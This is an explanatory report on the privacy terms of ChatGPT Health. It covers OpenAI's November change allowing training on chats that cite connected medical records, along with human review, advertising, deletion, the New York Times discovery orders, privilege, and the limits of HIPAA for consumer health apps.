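One can reasonably argue that the January promise still holds. OpenAI made it about Health chats, files and memories as such, has never announced its withdrawal for that material, and could easily have meant "controls" to include it. But the November notice has no exception for the project, and an old chat that quotes a hospital record fits the phrase "conversations that reference Connected Health Accounts data" at least as well as a new one does. The notice doesn't cover an old chat about an uploaded PDF, so OpenAI's ordinary rules would apply to that chat unless the January promise survives.

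OpenAI could settle this with a one-line answer. Until it does, an early user who wants the January protection should turn the setting off, although that may not help with chats OpenAI has already used.

### What the words cover

OpenAI's remaining promise is not to train its "foundation models" on synced data. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages of development as preparing data, pre-training, post-training, and evaluation and improvement after release. Based on that description, the promise should cover later refinements of a model as well as its first training run.

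The promise doesn't clearly cover training smaller, separate models, such as one that looks for trends in heart-rate data or flags suspicious requests. It may not cover testing either, since a company can run a finished model on real records and count the mistakes without training it. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses synced data for either purpose. Both gaps existed in January, when the promise used the same term.

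For conversations, OpenAI uses the softer phrase "improve our models", but this use of health chats is not limited to tests or minor systems. In the notice's list of controls, OpenAI describes the choice as whether conversations and memories help to "improve and train the foundational models that power ChatGPT".

"Content derived from" synced data is the broadest of the new terms. If the patient in the cholesterol example asks ChatGPT for a table of every LDL reading since 2019, the synced originals remain excluded from training, but the table is derived content, and OpenAI may train on it if the setting is on. The table contains the same numbers and dates, so excluding the originals doesn't necessarily keep that information out of training. Selecting a lab result in the Health tab can also create derived content, without the user typing anything.

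How much of the record can pass into training this way depends on what people ask. A question about one result may bring in two numbers, while a request to "summarise my medical history for a new doctor", the sort of task OpenAI recommends, may bring in twenty years of diagnoses.

Keeping the two categories apart would also be technically difficult for OpenAI. To answer the cholesterol question, the model needs the relevant part of the record along with the user's message. If OpenAI later trains on the conversation, it must leave that part out to keep its promise about synced data. The training example would then include the answer "last year's figure was 140" without the record that supported it, and many such examples could teach a model to state figures without evidence. OpenAI could avoid this by removing the figures or by learning only from users' reactions to answers, but it hasn't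 explained what it does.

### Who may read a chat

None of the three promises meant that nobody would read a health chat. In general guidance on its consumer services that was current in early December, OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and contractors may look at users' content:

- investigating abuse or a security incident
- providing support or fixing a fault
- handling legal matters
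- improving models, unless the user has opted out

The first three apply regardless of the user's setting. Suppose someone who has opted out asks ChatGPT how to get a second opioid prescription from another doctor without the first doctor finding out. If OpenAI investigates this as possible misuse, an employee or contractor may read the chat, including anything ChatGPT quoted from the person's medication list. In the November notice, OpenAI separately lists preventing misuse among its purposes for Health data, and "safety monitoring and improvement services" among the work it gives to outside companies.

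To improve its models, OpenAI may also send selected content to contractors, who label or grade examples so that software can learn from them. A contractor who grades ChatGPT's explanation of a biopsy result has to read the explanation. Until November, OpenAI's promise on training should have kept conversations about connected data out of this work. It no longer does for users with the setting on, and OpenAI acknowledges this in the notice by linking to an account of how it "uses and may review content".

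For most people, a reviewer reading their chat is a more realistic privacy risk than a model memorising it. An attacker trying to extract a chat from a model has to find one passage among an enormous number and may get nothing, while a reviewer opens the chat directly. The reviewer will usually not know the patient and has no reason to care who they are, but a chat can contain a name, a clinic and a date of birth, especially if the user has pasted in a letter.

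OpenAI limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and security beforehand, and logs every access. This partly answers one question the January launch left open, which was what record OpenAI keeps when staff read users' data. However, the policy is a general one, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The same guidance asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". That advice is sensible for a chatbot but is hard to reconcile with a feature whose purpose is to import medical records.

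### OpenAI's reason for the change

OpenAI says it made the change to help make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which is plausible. In January it reported that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times, but test cases written by physicians tend to be tidier than real hospital records. In a real conversation, ChatGPT might warn a patient about a drug they stopped taking two years ago but that the hospital never removed from their chart, and the patient might correct it in the next message. If thousands of people make similar corrections, OpenAI can find a common error that its own tests missed. Better handling of old medication lists would then help every Health user, including those who had opted out.

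OpenAI could already train on the many health chats that used no connected data, if users had left the setting on. The November rule adds conversations that draw on medical records. These are the best examples for teaching a model to read a chart, and also the most likely to contain a precise and identifiable medical history. The gains OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in July came while it was promising to keep Health conversations out of training.

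OpenAI could have asked each Health user once whether to share the chats that used their records, and left those chats out until the user agreed. It would have received fewer chats, and the people who agreed might have differed from other patients, perhaps by being younger or having less to hide. A model that learned mainly from them could have served the rest less well. These are real drawbacks, but most Health users had already turned off the permission prompts, so they don't seem especially reluctant, even if sharing with OpenAI's trainers is a bigger step.

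OpenAI's reason explains why it wants these conversations, but it doesn't justify treating an old, general setting as permission to use them after OpenAI told the same users that the setting didn't affect conversations that used their records.

### Advertising

OpenAI has narrowed its promise about advertising too. In January, it said it did not use Health conversations, memories or files for ads, and showed no ads in Health. In July, it said it did not target ads using connected data or conversations that used that data. The November notice excludes only "data synced via Connected Health Accounts" from ad targeting, as does the help page of 30 November.

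OpenAI hasn't said that it now uses health conversations to target ads. The notice expressly allows it to use them to improve models but doesn't address using them for ads. This omission matters mainly because OpenAI had ruled out using them for ads until November, when it removed that assurance without replacing it.

OpenAI still says that it does not sell users' personal data, including data from Health, or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Neither assurance prevents targeting, because OpenAI could choose an ad for someone without giving the advertiser any data. For example, it could show an ad for low-fat ready meals in response to a chat about an LDL of 162. The food company would not see the chat, but if it had asked OpenAI to show the ad only to people trying to lower their cholesterol, it could infer something about anyone who clicked. OpenAI's general advertising rules,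 which are on a separate page, may forbid this, but users can't learn that from the Health notice.

The Record reported that Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted an "airtight" separation partly because of advertising, and his concern has become more pressing since OpenAI dropped that separation. ChatGPT can now remember from a Health conversation that someone is trying to lower their cholesterol, and use that when they ask for a shopping list. If OpenAI chose an ad to match the list, the ad could reflect the person's lab result even though OpenAI hadn't used synced data to target it. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because OpenAI describes that setting as a control over its models, not its ads.

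## Deletion, retention and demands from courts

Turning off model improvement limits what OpenAI may do with new health chats, but does not delete data OpenAI already holds. To remove information, a user can disconnect a source, delete a chat, delete a memory or close the account. Each action removes different copies of the same information, and a court can order OpenAI to keep a copy that the user has deleted.

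### What each act removes

When a user disconnects a hospital, new results stop arriving, and OpenAI deletes the data synced from that hospital within 30 days. The Accounts screen updates within seconds, so the hospital may disappear from the list weeks before OpenAI deletes the data. Chats that quoted the data stay until the user deletes them. A family history typed into the Health profile didn't sync from any source, so it may well stay too until the user removes it by hand.

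A deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, and support staff can't restore it. Deleting a chat doesn't remove the synced health record, so ChatGPT can read the same lab result again in the next chat. An archived chat remains stored, along with any connected data it mentions, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

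The data still exists during those 30 days. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, quote the company telling a court in May that it has a "30-day preservation period" even for material marked for deletion, "so that we can go back".

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for longer for security or legal reasons. It also keeps chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reproduces the clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that ties this second exception to users who allow model improvement. The November change to training therefore also limited what deletion removes. If a user with the setting on asks about a biopsy report and later deletes the chat, OpenAI can keep a de-identified copy that it has already added to its training material. Deleting the chat also wouldn't undo any training that had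 already used it.

OpenAI lets users delete memories "at any time" but does not state in its Health notice how long removal takes. Its general policy of removing deleted personal data within 30 days presumably applies. Deleting a memory does not delete the chat it came from, so ChatGPT may pick up the same fact from that chat again.

Closing the account deletes the most data. OpenAI puts the account's chats on the same 30-day deletion schedule, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and a deletion request through its privacy portal also covers Health data. But OpenAI's Health instructions don't explain what happens to the hospital login when an account closes, so it is safer to disconnect each source, then remove ChatGPT from the hospital portal's list of linked apps, and close the account last.

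### One lab result, seven copies

The LDL reading of 162 can end up in seven places. The table shows which action removes each copy. It does not cover anything OpenAI must keep for legal or security reasons.

| Copy | Disconnect hospital | Delete chat | Delete memory | Close account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own record | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Intermediary's copy | Deleted at b.well under the January design; not specified since July | Stays | Stays | Not specified |
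| OpenAI's synced copy | Deleted within 30 days | Stays | Stays | Should go within 30 days |
| Chat quoting the result | Stays | Deleted within 30 days | Stays | Deleted within 30 days |
| Memory drawn from the chat | Stays | May stay | Deleted | Should go within 30 days |
| Copy an outside app received | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| De-identified copy for training | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

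In January, OpenAI promised that the intermediary, b.well, would delete its copy of a user's data, but set no deadline and didn't mention OpenAI's own synced copy. The current promise covers only OpenAI's systems. Users who want both copies deleted can ask through OpenAI's privacy portal, because b.well handles deletion requests through customers such as OpenAI.

To remove what an outside app such as Instacart has already received, the user has to ask the company that runs it.

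### When OpenAI may disclose health data

In its November notice, OpenAI allows itself to disclose personal data, including data from Health:

- to vendors and service providers working on its instructions
- to meet a legal obligation, or when it believes in good faith that it has to
- to detect or prevent fraud and other illegal activity
- to protect the safety and security of its products, staff, users or the public
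- to defend its rights and property or protect itself against legal liability
- when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law
- in connection with a business transaction
- to people and companies with whom the user chooses to share

Most of this is standard for an internet company. Service providers receive the minimum content they need and must keep it confidential, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The clauses on illegal activity matter more for health data, because they let OpenAI act on its own judgement, without a court order. Andrew Crawford told The Record that people should be especially cautious about sharing reproductive health information, because his question about police requests had gone unanswered. A woman who asks ChatGPT about ending a pregnancy in a state that bans abortion can't tell from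 the notice how OpenAI would respond to a police enquiry. Nothing suggests that OpenAI volunteers such chats to the police, but the notice doesn't prohibit it.

### What a sale or bankruptcy could mean

OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' personal data, but under the clause on business transactions, the data could still go to a buyer if OpenAI sold all or part of its business. In its January article, The Record gave the example of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, where many customers were alarmed to find their data for sale to the highest bidder.

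23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding genetic data on about 15 million people. That July, a nonprofit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought most of the business for $305 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. This was a better outcome than many customers had feared, but they had no say in who bought their data, and the only sure way to keep it from the buyer was to delete it before the sale.

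If a bankrupt company has promised not to pass personal information to outsiders, US law requires it to sell that information in a way that fits the promise or get a judge's approval after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale. This rule may protect ChatGPT Health users less, because OpenAI's notice already provides for disclosure in a business transaction. A buyer could also revise the notice later, as OpenAI did in November.

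### Warrants, subpoenas and discovery

American authorities and litigants have three main ways to demand a chat. To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to obtain because prosecutors, agencies and lawyers can often issue one without a judge first reviewing it, although the recipient can ask a court to cancel it. In civil discovery, the two sides of a lawsuit must give each other relevant evidence. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may hand over, particularly in civil cases, but how it applies to chatbots is unsettled.

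An opponent in a civil lawsuit will often find it simpler to request ChatGPT data from the user than from OpenAI. Suppose a woman sues over a car accident that injured her back. The other driver's lawyers can already seek her hospital records, so the synced copy in ChatGPT adds little. Her chats could be much more useful to them, for instance if she once asked whether her pain might come from an old gym injury. Once she expects a lawsuit, she generally has to keep relevant chats, and a court can penalise her for deleting them.

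### The New York Times case

People can also lose control of their chats because of a lawsuit they are not involved in. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied its articles to build AI models. Other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their journalism.

In January 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs. Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would. On 13 May, Wang directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked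 for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. In an objection filed on 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

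OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. However, logs already saved would remain accessible, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The company gave no date for deleting the data. A chat about an HIV test that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, may therefore still have been in OpenAI's legal archive that autumn.

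The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion, and the publishers say they later asked for 120 million. They settled for OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered targeted searches instead. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported.

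OpenAI removed identifying details before handing over the conversations, which only the publishers' outside lawyers and hired technical experts were to see. The version it produced on 15 December contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation if spread over the full 20 million. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Heavier redaction makes the people in the chats harder to recognise but can destroy the evidence.

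In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order as requiring OpenAI to de-identify them too. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang put off a decision on penalties.

The publishers asked for penalties again on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI hid its ability to search its logs and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to have the jury told of the court's findings. These are one side's claims, but the publishers quote Wang as saying in February that there was "an ongoing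 issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. If OpenAI did keep deleting chats, some users had their chats deleted as OpenAI had promised, but in violation of a court order.

Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for their written arguments by 17 July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the sanctions motion appears to have followed by early December. The underlying copyright case is also undecided. On 4 September, the Authors Guild, which represents writers in related claims, asked Stein to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed its members' copyrights (Authors Guild, 2026).

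The sample of 20 million conversations can't include any from ChatGPT Health, because it ends more than a year before the launch. The data preserved from 2025 also predates the launch. The sample must still contain a good deal about people's health. If only one in twenty conversations touched on the subject, that would be a million conversations.

A similar order today would probably cover Health users' chats, including any that quote a medical record. The 2025 order concerned output logs, so it might not have covered synced records, but another judge could issue a broader one. OpenAI's promises to delete data within 30 days include an exception for legal obligations. Users can reduce the risk by deleting sensitive chats early, since a preservation order can't recover what OpenAI has already erased.

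### Why chats with ChatGPT aren't privileged

A legal privilege lets someone keep a communication out of evidence even when it is relevant. Most US states have a privilege for what patients tell their doctors, with exceptions such as when patients make their own health an issue in a lawsuit. Federal courts recognise no general doctor–patient privilege, but in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy with licensed professionals, including social workers.

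These privileges depend on a relationship with a professional. ChatGPT has no licence, and OpenAI says that Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Some chatbot users mistakenly told Kwesi and colleagues that the law protected their chats as it protects conversations with a therapist. Connecting a record may also weaken a patient's existing privilege, because an opponent could argue that the patient waived it by sharing the record with OpenAI.

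Courts have started to rule on AI chats, though mostly in disputes about legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. OpenAI's Health notice contains similar terms, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a health chat. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. But that decision was based on a rule protecting preparation for a lawsuit, which wouldn't cover ordinary health questions.

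Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order in June 2025 by proposing an "AI privilege". VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* compared this to the confidentiality of talking to a doctor or lawyer. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee* offers the proposal some support. The Court held that therapy depends on candour, and that courts would gain little by denying the privilege because patients who feared disclosure wouldn't say anything useful as evidence. A man who can't afford a doctor might likewise keep a symptom from ChatGPT if he thought his wife's divorce lawyer could read about it.

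It's less clear that people need a privilege before they will confide in a chatbot. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health without one, though some may do so only because they wrongly believe they are protected. Therapists also accept duties in return for the law's trust in the relationship and can lose their licence for betraying that trust, while OpenAI has no equivalent licence. And since people also use ChatGPT for tax, homework and other tasks, a court would have to separate the medical parts of a conversation from the rest.

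A broad privilege could also help AI companies hide evidence against themselves. The publishers accused OpenAI of this in a November 2025 letter filed in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), calling its concern for users' privacy "simply a pretext". Users had a real privacy interest in those chats, whatever OpenAI's motives, but a company shouldn't be able to use that interest to avoid scrutiny of its own conduct.

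The better proposal is a narrow privilege that belongs to the user, covers requests for health advice and lets courts examine de-identified logs when the company is on trial. With the usual exception for patients who make their own health an issue in a lawsuit, it would not protect the woman with the back injury, but it could help someone whose chats became relevant to another person's lawsuit.

Keeping less data would help in more situations. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company serious about privacy would collect less data and keep it only as long as it needed to. If OpenAI erased health chats after three months unless the user chose to save them, there would be less for a court to demand or a thief to steal. But patients with long illnesses may want to look back at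 what they asked a year ago, and they would have to remember to save those chats.

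## Why HIPAA does not follow the record into ChatGPT

The limits on what OpenAI may keep and disclose come mostly from its own notice. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law of 1996, regulates only particular holders of health information, and OpenAI isn't one of them when it runs Health for consumers. The law therefore protects a cholesterol result at the hospital but not the same result in Health, though many patients would expect it to.

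The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, notes, for example, that HIPAA protects the prescription list a pharmacy keeps but not the same list in the discount app where the customer found a coupon.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA's rules apply to the three kinds of covered entity listed in eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, and some of the rules also apply to contractors, known as business associates. The table compares the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) with what OpenAI does in Health.

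| Category | Definition, in short | OpenAI's role in Health |
|---|---|---|
| Health plan | Provides medical care or pays for it, as an insurer does | OpenAI doesn't insure anyone |
| Clearinghouse | Converts health information into or out of the standard formats for transactions such as claims | OpenAI doesn't process claims |
| Health-care provider | Furnishes, bills or is paid for health care, and sends health information electronically in a standard transaction | OpenAI charges some users a subscription but doesn't bill insurers |
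| Business associate | Handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity | OpenAI acts for the user, not the hospital |

OpenAI comes closest to being a health care provider, but HIPAA covers providers only if they exchange claims or similar transactions electronically with insurers, which OpenAI does not do. A therapist who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an insurer can fall outside HIPAA for the same reason. OpenAI would therefore not be covered even if it were paid for health care. Someone could argue that it is, because "health care" in the rules includes counselling and assessment of a person's condition, and ChatGPT explains biopsy reports to paying subscribers. OpenAI says Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

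HIPAA's definition of a business associate includes a company that offers patients a personal health record on behalf of a covered entity. Health looks a lot like a personal health record, so OpenAI's status depends on whether it offers Health on a covered entity's behalf. If a hospital hired OpenAI to provide Health to its patients, HIPAA would bind OpenAI for that work, even with the same software and data. A doctor who only recommends Health to a patient has not hired OpenAI. OpenAI also rules out the hospital arrangement by declining to sign a business associate agreement for Health, the contract HIPAA requires between a covered entity and a business associate.

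Under HIPAA, protected health information is information that identifies a person, relates to their health, care or payment for care, and was "created or received by" a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse. An LDL reading of 162 with the patient's name attached still meets this definition after it reaches ChatGPT, because a hospital created it. But HIPAA's rules for handling such information apply only to covered entities and business associates, so meeting the definition doesn't protect the copy OpenAI holds.

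Information can also come under HIPAA later. If someone types a list of the past month's headaches into ChatGPT, no provider has created or received it. If they then send the list to their doctor, the doctor's copy becomes protected health information, but HIPAA still doesn't apply to the original in ChatGPT.

### The right of access

HIPAA gives patients the right to get their records and, within limits, to have them sent to an app they choose. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, explains how this works in *The access right, health apps, & APIs*. HHS first published this guidance in April 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *HHS Clarifies HIPAA Liability for EHR System Developers*, and last reviewed it in May 2025.

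According to HHS, whether HIPAA applies to an app depends on whom the app works for. If an app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, information it receives at the patient's direction is "no longer subject to the protections of the HIPAA Rules". The hospital isn't liable for how the app then uses the information or for a later breach at the app. If the app works for the hospital, HIPAA continues to apply and the hospital may be liable for the app's mistakes.

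The hospital generally can't refuse the transfer on the grounds that it distrusts the app. According to HHS, it must send the record even if the app will share the data for research or doesn't encrypt stored data, as long as it can readily produce the record in the format the app uses. It also can't require an independent app to sign a business associate agreement first. HIPAA therefore requires the hospital to send the record to a company that HIPAA doesn't regulate. This protects patients from hospitals that would rather not share records, but it leaves patients to judge whether the app is safe.

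In January 2020, the court ruling in *Ciox Health v. Azar* narrowed the right to send records to third parties so that it covers only electronic copies of information in an electronic health record. HHS keeps its guidance in force only where it is consistent with the ruling. ChatGPT receives this kind of electronic copy, so the ruling changes little here.

After the transfer, there are two copies of the cholesterol result. HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy, but not the one in ChatGPT.

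### Does connecting a record "remove" its protection?

Connecting a hospital to ChatGPT Health gives OpenAI a second copy of the patient's records. HIPAA doesn't protect that copy, but it still protects the hospital's originals. In January, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told The Record that people who connected their charts "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records", and called this dangerous. Her statement is right about OpenAI's copy, but a reader could easily take "those records" to mean the hospital's originals.

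Geoghegan also said that ChatGPT was bound only by OpenAI's "own disclosures and promises". EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an excerpt from a Startup Fortune article, goes further, describing the data as governed entirely by OpenAI's terms of service. That overstates the case, because federal consumer-protection law and some state health-data laws also apply. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some Health information may fall under laws in Washington and Nevada. "Quietly moved" is also unfair, since the patient starts the transfer and OpenAI's help page directly answers a question about HIPAA, though in legal language that may be hard for patients to follow.

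Geoghegan's warning that OpenAI could change its terms has proved more accurate, since in November the company revised its consumer notice to allow training on conversations that quote connected records. If OpenAI had held those records as a hospital's business associate, revising the notice would not have been enough, because both HIPAA and its contract with the hospital would have had to allow that use.

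### What the copy in ChatGPT lacks

The patient keeps all their HIPAA rights against the hospital but has none against OpenAI. In practice, the copy in ChatGPT lacks four things:

- Legal limits on use and disclosure. A hospital may use or disclose a record only as the Privacy Rule allows or the patient authorises. It needs written authorisation to sell the record and for most marketing.
- The Security Rule, which requires covered entities and business associates to assess risks to electronic records and maintain administrative, physical and technical safeguards.
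- HIPAA's breach duties. A hospital must notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, unless it can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. A separate Federal Trade Commission rule may require OpenAI to give notice.
- HHS as a place to complain. Patients can ask it to investigate a hospital, and it can impose fines, but HIPAA gives it no power over OpenAI's consumer product.

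The greatest loss is probably HIPAA's limits on how data can be used. OpenAI already protects data under agreements with hospitals, so it evidently knows how to meet HIPAA's security requirements. It may well apply many of the same safeguards to consumer data, but they don't restrict what OpenAI itself does with a chat.

### What HIPAA allows hospitals to do

HIPAA is more permissive than most patients think. A hospital doesn't need consent to share a record for treatment, payment or "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality reviews and staff training. It may also give records to the police in response to a court order or subpoena, and in some situations without either.

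Hospitals may sell de-identified records without telling the patients. Under one of HIPAA's two methods of de-identification, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and record numbers, and must not know that what remains could identify someone. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data, so an AI company could train a model on a patient's de-identified hospital records, and the patient would have no setting to prevent it. b.well, the company that fetched records for the January design, describes a multibillion-dollar trade in such data in *The Higher Floor*, its defence of consumer health apps.

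HIPAA also gives patients no general right to have a hospital delete their records. Such a right would be a bad idea, because the next doctor may need the medical history. Patients can't sue a hospital for violating HIPAA either. They can ask for a list of disclosures, but the hospital may leave out those it made for treatment, payment and operations.

From this, b.well concludes that patients "actually gain more privacy protections" when their data moves outside HIPAA. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is partly true. ChatGPT users can delete their chats and disconnect a source, and some have rights under state law that they do not have against their hospital.

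When a patient connects a record to ChatGPT Health, the hospital keeps its copy and can still sell de-identified data from it. The patient gains rights over the new copy, but another company could now misuse or lose it. b.well and the critics it is answering both mistakenly treat the record as a single thing that moves from one set of laws to another.

b.well's case also depends partly on the CARIN Code of Conduct, a voluntary set of privacy rules for consumer health apps. According to b.well, the code requires apps to ask users to accept any material change to a privacy notice, and users who decline can take their data and leave. b.well says it has signed the code but doesn't say that OpenAI has. If OpenAI had followed the code in November, it would have had to ask Health users to accept the new training rule.

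### When a doctor pastes notes into ChatGPT

A doctor who copies a patient's discharge summary into an ordinary ChatGPT account and asks for a plainer version has probably violated HIPAA. If the patient then pastes in the same summary with the same request, HIPAA does not regulate what the patient has done.

A doctor who types identifiable patient notes into ChatGPT is disclosing them under HIPAA, because the doctor is a covered entity or works for one, and the law defines disclosure broadly. OpenAI would be receiving the information to help with the doctor's work, so the doctor or hospital would first need a business associate agreement, which OpenAI doesn't offer for ordinary consumer accounts. The blogger Dissent reported in *Why Doctors Using ChatGPT Are Unknowingly Violating HIPAA* (2023) that the health-policy scholar Genevieve Kanter was already warning about this practice.

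Deleting the patient's name may not be enough. The 18 identifiers also include most dates linked to the patient, so a note that still gives the day of admission doesn't meet that standard.

HIPAA may apply to OpenAI even without a contract, because a company becomes a business associate through the work it does for a covered entity. One could argue that OpenAI takes on that role whenever a doctor uses a consumer account for patient care. OpenAI would reply that it didn't agree to do such work and had no way of knowing about it. That defence is reasonable for a single pasted note, but would be weaker if OpenAI knew that a clinic was doing this every day. The patient is unlikely to find out in either case.

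### OpenAI's products for clinicians

OpenAI offers other versions of ChatGPT for this kind of work. ChatGPT for Healthcare is for organisations, and ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians on 22 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

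A business associate agreement makes OpenAI answerable under HIPAA for the patient information it handles for the customer. A clinician's account doesn't automatically include one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* tells users not to enter protected health information until they have signed an agreement in the settings, and to sign only if they have the authority. A doctor who owns a practice can probably sign, but a junior doctor at a large hospital probably can't, because the hospital decides which contractors may handle its records. If the junior doctor signs anyway, the hospital may still have a HIPAA problem. OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from these accounts, with or without an agreement.

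Even a valid agreement covers only some features. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists web search, projects and dots as covered, but excludes improved memory, browser use in the cloud and scheduled tasks that respond to activity in connected apps. OpenAI also handles web searches differently in these workspaces, running them on its own index without sending the queries to outside search companies such as Microsoft's Bing. It makes no such promise in its description of consumer Health.

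OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (1 September 2026) announced that hospitals could connect their Epic record systems to ChatGPT for Healthcare. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT reads the chart to answer. Clinicians sign in with their own Epic accounts, see only the patients they already have permission to see, and can't change the chart through ChatGPT. The integration isn't available in ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI warns hospitals that switching on the plugin, or clicking past a warning about health data, doesn't create or extend an agreement.

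The same LDL reading can therefore reach OpenAI by two routes. If the patient's doctor retrieves it through Epic under an agreement, HIPAA applies to what OpenAI holds for the hospital. If the patient connects their records from the same hospital to ChatGPT at home, HIPAA doesn't apply to that copy. The patient chooses only the second route, because a hospital that uses ChatGPT for treatment doesn't generally need the patient's consent. A doctor may still ask ChatGPT about a patient who refuses to connect their records to it.

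### An intermediary that works for both sides

b.well serves hospitals and insurers as well as technology companies. In b.well's *Smart Connect™ Terms of Use & Privacy and Security Notice* (2026), it explains that it isn't a covered entity but that HIPAA applies to it because many of its customers are. A ChatGPT user could read this and conclude that HIPAA protects their data while b.well handles it. It probably doesn't.

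b.well is a hospital's business associate when the hospital hires it to give patients a health record under the hospital's name, but it isn't working for the hospital when it collects records for an independent consumer app at the patient's request. HHS reasons similarly about companies that make record systems. Such a company is a business associate when it runs a hospital's system, but HIPAA doesn't make it liable for what happens to data in its own app that it sells to the public as a separate line of business.

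b.well says it applies the same data practices to all its business customers, whether or not HIPAA regulates them. This may give ChatGPT users' data much the same day-to-day security as a hospital's data. But if a thief stole both from b.well, HIPAA would require notice to the hospital's patients, while the ChatGPT users would depend on other laws and on b.well's contract with OpenAI.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. The Sequoia Project's *IAS Provider Requirements* (2026) says that companies retrieving records for individuals through the national exchange network must publish a privacy and security notice and get the individual's consent. Companies accept these duties by joining the network, and the duties may not apply to records that b.well fetches for ChatGPT through an ordinary portal login.

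### Extend HIPAA, write a new law or rely on consumer law

Congress could add consumer health apps to HIPAA's list of covered entities, which would give patients familiar rules and a regulator that knows health data. But those rules were written for organisations that treat patients and pay for care. They allow these organisations to share records for "operations" without asking, which makes sense in a hospital, where a billing clerk has to see the chart. The same permission could let OpenAI do more without consent than its current notice allows. b.well adds that HIPAA's provisions on coroners and public-health reporting make little sense for an app.

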